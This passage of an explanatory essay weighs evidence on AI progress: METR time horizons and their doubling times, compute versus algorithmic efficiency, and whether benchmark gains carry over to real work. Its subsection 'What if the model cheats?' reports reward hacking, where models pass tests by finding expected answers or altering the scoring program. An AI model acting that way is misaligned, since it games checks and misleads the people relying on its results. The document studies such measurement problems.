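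| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | after |
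| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | none | after |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, the part of the calculation that discourages extreme curves. This lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR had first listed Opus 4.6, for example, at 14.5 hours. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in the table is slightly too small because only the Opus 4.6 value includes the correction.

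The uncertainty is a bigger problem than the correction. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model solves some tasks and fails harder ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The problem was worse for Mythos Preview, and METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

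Even so, the uncertainty is far too small for progress to have stalled over the whole period. If GPT-4 was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6 at the bottom, the horizon still grew more than fortyfold in three years. But the intervals are too wide to judge the pace over a few months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical accident.

Some evidence suggested that the top values were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, cites AI agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Such work would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a half-day horizon would suggest. However, these jobs were unusually well specified.

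### Does the horizon double every seven months or every three?

The 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 tables give three doubling times, depending on where the calculation starts. The last column converts each into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
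| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Forecasts depend on which rate is used. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 13 hours at the slowest of these rates and to nearly 300 hours at the fastest.

The answers differ because growth was uneven. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and the horizon doubled roughly every seven months to reach GPT-4's 3.5 minutes four years later. Growth then slowed sharply, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, had a horizon of only 5 minutes. Over the next eighteen months, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, doubling six times, or once every three months. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore shows faster growth than one that starts in 2023, because it leaves out most of the slow period.

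Choosing the starting date after looking at the data can make growth look faster than it normally is. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for its estimate of the doubling time since 2023, but none for the estimate since 2024, which uses fewer models. Still, the release of the first reasoning models in late 2024 is a good reason to expect a change of pace around then. Epoch AI also found a change in the horizon's growth when it judged curves by how well they predicted later results.

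The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated task length fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

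To fit its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time hardly made tasks harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

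This makes the growth of 2024 less impressive, because most of the rise from GPT-4o's 5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 was in the easy stretch. But the later growth, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320, was outside that stretch and took only nine months. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months over that period, so the pace since early 2025 has been well above the old one.

### How reliable are the human times?

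The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five. It estimated the times for the rest, and such estimates are easy to get wrong. If the tasks near a model's limit take half as long as METR thinks, the model's horizon is about half as long too.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exact, so the reanalysis added the uncertainty from timing small numbers of people and from using estimates. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR underestimated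 every task's length by half, correcting the error would double all the horizons without changing how fast they grow.

METR's average time for a task also leaves out people who failed it. If the slower people give up or run out of time, the average covers only the faster ones and the task looks shorter than it is. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR points to a bias in the other direction, because the people it hires start each task without background, and an employee who already knows the code might finish much sooner. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

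Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and consists of the researchers' peers. Most of the people METR contracts attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they are faster than typical programmers, the tasks look shorter than they would for typical programmers, and the models' horizons come out too low. This is a fair criticism of the horizon lengths, but it's a weak argument against their growth, because old and new models are measured against the same people's times.

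The growth rate would be wrong if the bias changed with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check how it assigned the tasks.

### Is a 50% success rate too low?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos Preview result, Marcus mainly objects that a model can reach a 16-hour horizon while failing half the time. He considers reliability the central weakness of today's AI, and the chart doesn't require it. He adds that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the bar is 80% success, and even more if it is 95%.

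He is right that choosing 50% makes a model sound more useful than it is. Succeeding half the time may be good enough when someone can check the result quickly and try again, but not when a mistake is serious or hard to notice. METR replies that measuring performance at a higher standard, such as 99%, would require many more tasks, and very short ones. In the worked example, the model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of 71 seconds. A single faulty task could also distort the result, because at that level the model can fail only one task in a hundred.

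METR also publishes 80% horizons and says they have grown at a very similar rate to its 50% horizons. But the gap between the two was wider for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-4. GPT-4's 80% horizon was 37 seconds, about a sixth of its 50% horizon. In METR's first published results for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was 63 minutes, a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. Part of the difference may be noise, since METR had so few long tasks. Even by the stricter 80% standard, the horizon grew about a hundredfold in three years.

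### What if the model cheats?

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or changing the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, then has several people review them.

In June 2026, METR reported three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model makes six attempts at four-hour tasks, solving three honestly, cheating in two and failing in one. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating attempts count as failures and about 83% if they count as successes.

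| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon, with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 6, or 50% | 4 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 4, or 75% | about 14 hours |
| Counts as success | 5 of 6, or 83% | about 26 hours |

None of these treatments is obviously correct. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempt out can overrate the model, because it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do. Counting the attempt as a success measures whether the model can fool the marking program. For an employer who wants the work done, counting it as a failure seems the most sensible.

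### Tasks with a clear right answer

A computer can score the results of nearly all the tasks behind the chart. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work: they involve no other people or AI agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

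METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Models did worse on messier tasks in its first paper, and in later research their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside one company finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October 2026.

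METR has also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Across all kinds of paid work, it expects some horizons to be very short and others thousands of times longer. A 16-hour horizon in software is no evidence that a model could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly, which is an example Marcus gives.

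Witkin's conclusion is too strong as a judgement on the chart. Software, machine learning and computer security are valuable work, and a model that can complete a task in them that takes a person a day is more useful than one limited to five-minute tasks. But the number applies only to tasks in those fields that have clear instructions and can be marked automatically.

### The update of November 2026

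In its update of 20 November, METR tried to address both the shortage of long tasks and the reliance on automatic marking. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research and development. They added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks.

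In the update, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. That is slower than the 89 days in the January table, but the tasks changed, so this doesn't show that progress slowed in 2026. The new figure is close to the 3.7-month doubling time measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. On work that a computer can mark, the horizon was still growing about twice as fast as in the 2025 paper. The lengths of the new long tasks are still partly estimates, and checking an estimate of several weeks would mean paying experts for several weeks of work.

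Some of the open-ended tasks required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the results of two. In one, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

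Tasks like these matter because an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running, as well as write the code for them. Companies also find it harder to train models for such decisions, because it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

Models had improved even at test design. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. The ratings come from a small group of experts using a rough scale, so they can show that newer models do better, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects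 trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

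## Is the progress due to better methods or to larger computers?

Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons all rose while companies were training models on much larger computers. These increases don't show whether methods also improved. According to the scale claim, methods improved little or not at all. The strongest version of the claim is that today's systems run ideas from the 1980s on far larger machines, and that the science has hardly advanced.

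There is good support for the claim that the progress is due to larger computers. Researchers in the 1980s already trained neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce errors, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues taught one to read handwritten digits. Companies still train networks this way, but on far larger machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate equivalent to roughly 3,000-fold in five years.

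### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accepts most of this account in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) but draws the opposite lesson from it. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues from the falling price of computation. During a single project, a researcher's computer stays about the same, so the quickest way to get a better result is to write human knowledge into the program. A few years later, computers are far more powerful, and a general method such as search or learning can use the extra power, while the handwritten knowledge is no better. The 2012 ImageNet contest fits this pattern, since a network that learned its own features beat systems that used features designed by experts.

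Sutton would argue that a method that keeps improving as computers grow is the most valuable idea a researcher can have, because many methods don't. For example, the word-counting program that could search five trillion tokens still couldn't replace a neural network. Sutton would therefore disagree with a sceptic who took the need for huge computers as a sign that the field lacks ideas. But his essay interprets history, and it doesn't measure how much of any particular gain came from better methods.

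### Old programs on new machines

The most direct test is to run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better methods had helped about as much as better hardware over those two decades.

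In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's digit reader with modern techniques. He kept the network at its original size, and it made 60% fewer errors, though the new training may have needed more computation. Another team found that by 2019 a network could match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

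These results rule out the claim that larger computers account for all of the progress, but they don't show how much of the progress in frontier language models came from better methods. Measuring that directly would require spending a modern training budget on a network designed in 2012. Companies have little reason to do this, so researchers have to estimate the answer.

### Effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs 900 units of compute to reach some score and a new one needs 300, the new one is three times as efficient. Multiplying a model's training compute by this gain gives its *effective compute*, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares a gain in efficiency to a larger fleet of computers, because both have the same effect.

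Suppose that training compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold each year, or 225-fold in two years. Over those two years, larger computers alone would produce 25-fold growth, and better methods alone 9-fold. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to split the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives 59% to compute and 41% to methods.

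### How fast are methods improving?

Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from 231 language models of 2012 to 2023, using their perplexity on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They started from a known formula for how a model's loss L falls as it gets more adjustable numbers (N) and more training text (D):

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, then fit those factors to the recorded results. They found that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, which is an improvement of roughly three times a year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6 times).

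At that rate, better methods contributed a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while compute grew about a million-fold. But no two models in the data show a gain close to 22,000. Larger computers and newer methods also arrived together, so it is hard to separate their effects with a formula. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho also concedes that his calculation assumed all companies have equally good methods at any one time, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

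*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its own capability index instead of perplexity. It looks at families of Llama models that Meta trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's capability by 0.168 points. Among the most capable models, the improvement that compute could not explain was 0.297 points a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

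That estimate is fragile because it depends on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. Extra compute seems to have helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to better methods.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on an average that he weighted by his own judgement.

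Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the result is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call *distillation*. Scher gives the example of two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one was trained with about a tenth of the compute and scored higher.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
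|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models, mostly pretraining | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

The estimates of 3-fold and 60-fold a year differ partly because Ho and colleagues left out everything that happens after pretraining, while Scher included it. Scher's method is also very sensitive to individual models. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong objected that its detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and added that companies may have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but he and the reader both think 3-fold is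 too low for catch-up progress.

Ho now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year across all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He finds that rate suspicious, though. It implies that efficiency improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but the two networks don't look very different.

### Gains that appear only on large computers

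A few changes of method may explain much of this improvement if they help more on larger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with modern and older components. Most individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the move from a recurrent network to a Transformer, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their benefits overlap.

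The researchers then trained recurrent networks and Transformers at several sizes. The recurrent network needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continued up to the large computers of 2023, the recurrent network would need 352 times as much. Companies made training another 3.7 times as efficient by dividing their compute differently between the size of the network and the amount of training text, and everything else the study counted added a further factor of 2.6.

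The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The Transformer and the new split account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. So the study suggests that much of what looked like steady invention came from two discoveries whose benefits increased as computers grew.

The weak point is that the researchers used small experiments to estimate results at about 100,000 times the scale, as Epoch AI notes, and a small error in the trend could change the answer a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that other researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on recurrent networks, so recurrent networks may have done worse than they could have.

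If they are right, though, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. For example, a series of modern Transformers might use the same methods and differ only in training compute. Their efficiency gain over the recurrent network grows 63% a year, but their gain over a plain Transformer stays at twofold, so the measured growth is zero.

This supports the sceptic's case, because a graph of rising efficiency may partly reflect rising compute. But it also fits Sutton's argument. The Transformer dates from 2017, not the 1980s, and without it larger computers would have produced much less progress.

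### Better data

Another possible explanation is that companies now train on better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. The 2019 collection was made up of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection was drawn from the whole web, using a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

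The newer text alone made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or about 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the factor of 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that much of the supposed improvement in algorithms came from better data.

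Patel and Han scored their models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, and small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text because they can't store as much. They also warn against concluding that work on the networks hardly mattered. Much of that work keeps very large training runs from failing, which makes larger computers usable but doesn't save compute in small experiments.

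Better data is evidence against the claim that only the computers improved, since choosing good text takes research and skill. However, some of the gain may come from compute that isn't counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without BERT.

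### What falling prices show

Prices are a second check, and they are public, whereas companies often keep their training compute secret. If methods are improving, the same ability should get cheaper. Scher calculated that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year. He also cites an estimate of 40-fold from OpenAI, and estimates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold from Epoch AI for different levels of ability.

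The price of a completed task has fallen much more slowly, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. If a company cuts its price from $10 to $1 per million tokens, but a task that took 1,000 tokens now takes 5,000, the price of the task only halves, from one cent to half a cent. In Scher's Qwen example, the newer and smaller model cost more to use, even though the price per token was similar.

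*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study that Scher cites, takes the number of tokens into account. It found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because hardware got cheaper and companies competed. To remove those effects, the study considered only models that anyone can download and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was a factor of about 3 each year.

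That is close to the pretraining estimate of Ho and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured training efficiency while the price study measured the price of running a model, and a company can improve either without the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats the price estimate with caution, since it rests on two benchmarks and a few downloadable models over a short period.

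### How much of the credit belongs to compute?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that progress is due to larger computers. It compares 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro and attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. In its data, the best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements that spread through the whole field were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

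The 5,000-fold figure seems too high for the true frontier. Growth of five times a year would give only about 50-fold over that period. The study names Llama 2 as the best model up to September 2023, although GPT-4 had come out in March, so its starting point was probably below the true frontier. Its last frontier model, GPT-4.5, was also unusually large and used compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. Both choices make compute look more important.

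Better methods mattered much more for models behind the frontier. Among the major companies, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that even within one company, some models were 41 times as efficient as others.

Any such percentage also depends on how researchers divide gains that need both more compute and better methods. If a rectangle is one metre wide and one metre high, tripling its width adds two square metres, and so does tripling its height, but tripling both adds eight. Half of that gain appears only when both dimensions grow. Ho and colleagues used a standard method that averages over the order of the changes, which here would credit each change with four square metres. For the language models they studied, it attributed 60% to 95% of the gain to compute.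 Someone who asked how much of the gain would have disappeared without the Transformer could reach a much higher figure for methods.

Since 2023, developers have also moved some compute from training models to generating answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science tests as ordinary models would from ten times the pretraining compute. This change of method helped OpenAI's models improve during the years when they hardly got better at predicting text. But a reasoning model also needs more compute for each answer, so comparing models by training compute alone overstates the improvement in method.

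Larger computers therefore explain only part of the gains. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute. Still, in most of these estimates, compute accounts for more than half of the progress of language models up to early 2025, and several of the best methods would have helped little on small computers.

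Researchers also need large computers to discover better methods. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If new methods depend on such experiments, slower growth in compute would also slow their discovery. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

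*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers have found methods that suit large computers because they expected computers to get larger every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody can test this while compute is still growing severalfold each year.

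## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Better methods and larger computers have produced models that do well on tests. Some of the best evidence that their scores overstate how useful they are at work comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their own *agents* (language models that use tools to carry out a job in many steps) finish the tasks that staff give them.

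### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Forecasters often estimate this length by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. By Naam's count, this gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times too long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

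Some of this 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times as long as 16 minutes. The rest of the gap depends on newer models having kept to the old relation between index and horizon, which nobody has confirmed on METR's tasks.

The two kinds of task length also refer to different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times assume a specialist, a 16-minute task there might take one of METR's programmers 160 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Naam replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. He is right that this difference can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of it on the logarithmic scale these forecasts use.

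Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own data would give, because he adjusted it in the agents' favour. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and tools sometimes break during use. If one request in ten couldn't be completed for such reasons, an agent would have to complete 89% of the feasible requests to reach 80% overall. Naam reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions.

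OpenAI's way of judging success adds to the uncertainty. In its September post, OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. In over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once.

### Is the improvement slow?

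In November OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own, which allow a rough check of Naam's claim about slow growth. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's formula for the chance of success to the two rows above them. The fit treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
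| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the length doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest update. At 80% success, it hardly changed. The 80% values are far outside the range of the data, so they only illustrate the problem, and their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But they illustrate how the same records can show either rapid or very slow growth, depending on the success rate chosen.

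The 50% and 80% standards diverge because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. A fixed share of impossible requests could cause this, since it would lower the 80% figure much more than the 50% figure. Agents may also really have improved faster at difficult work than at avoiding careless mistakes. The 80% figure matters more to a user who can't easily check the results, and for that user Naam's pessimism seems justified.

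Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
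| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

An overall success rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. Agents would succeed 52% of the time if researchers gave them equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, and 65% of the time if three quarters of the tasks were monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the gain. Such changes can also hide improvement, because people tend to hand over harder jobs as they come to trust a tool.

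Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but that chart doesn't settle the matter. It covers a single period, so it shows a level but no growth rate. A second chart made the same way would be very useful.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value agents, even though the agents can't be trusted with a whole afternoon's work. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and Infobae reports that each researcher ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that sells the agents and don't pay to use them, so their enthusiasm is somewhat weaker evidence of the agents' value. Still, twenty agents that each save 15 minutes can be worth a lot to someone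 who knows how to check their work.

The researchers still credit people with nearly all the main ideas. Those who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had found key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

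### Developers with and without AI

To measure how much time agents save, researchers have to compare people working with AI to people working without it, because a record of what agents complete doesn't show the time saved.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

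This is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, and a reason to distrust surveys such as the one in which Anthropic's staff rated themselves 12 times as productive. The slowdown itself applies more narrowly, to developers who, like these, know their code so well that describing a change and checking the result can take longer than making it. The developers were doing individual tasks on projects they already knew, so the trial's design doesn't support an opinion article in The National that presents it as evidence that companies haven't reorganised themselves around AI.

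Unlike the first trial, METR's follow-up, which used newer tools, suggested that AI speeds developers up. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up by more than the raw data suggest. Some developers had refused to take part, or had kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it.

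If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five, the average saving is substantial. But if the developer keeps the first five out of the study, the results will show no saving. METR also found that many developers now run several agents at once. Someone who finishes four one-hour jobs together in two hours has doubled their output, but each job, timed separately, takes twice as long as before.

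*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by two METR researchers, avoids the first problem by giving everyone the same task. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

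The pilot had a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure, so the same ratio may not hold elsewhere. The pilot also compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helps, but the comparison is directly relevant to whether progress has stopped. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 by June. If progress had stalled, the newer model should not have made people that much faster.

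In March 2026 METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. At that rate, a model that scores 76% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable repair for only about 38% of the bugs. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the AI agents, because human programmers normally get comments and a second try when their work is rejected, and the agents did not.

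The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found a smaller gain in finished products than in code. In their study, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A team that made 180% more code changes and 30% more releases would be putting more than twice as many changes into each release. The releases may have improved, but it seems more likely that much of the extra code was waiting for review or wasn't worth much. Downloads are a hard test, though, because people don't get more time to try software when more of it is released.

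### Proofs of open problems

An AI office assistant that fails half the time is a nuisance, but in mathematics a method that fails 99 times and then finds a proof may still be very valuable, because people can discard the failures and a correct proof stays correct. This is one reason to expect the largest gains in mathematics, and recent reports from the field are striking.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, which software can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Therefore only the manuscripts that have passed a check, not all 722, show how much new mathematics the model can do.

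The month before, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. The institute awards a prize only after two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the solution. The lack of a prize is therefore not yet evidence against the claim, but a press report of OpenAI's announcement isn't independent confirmation.

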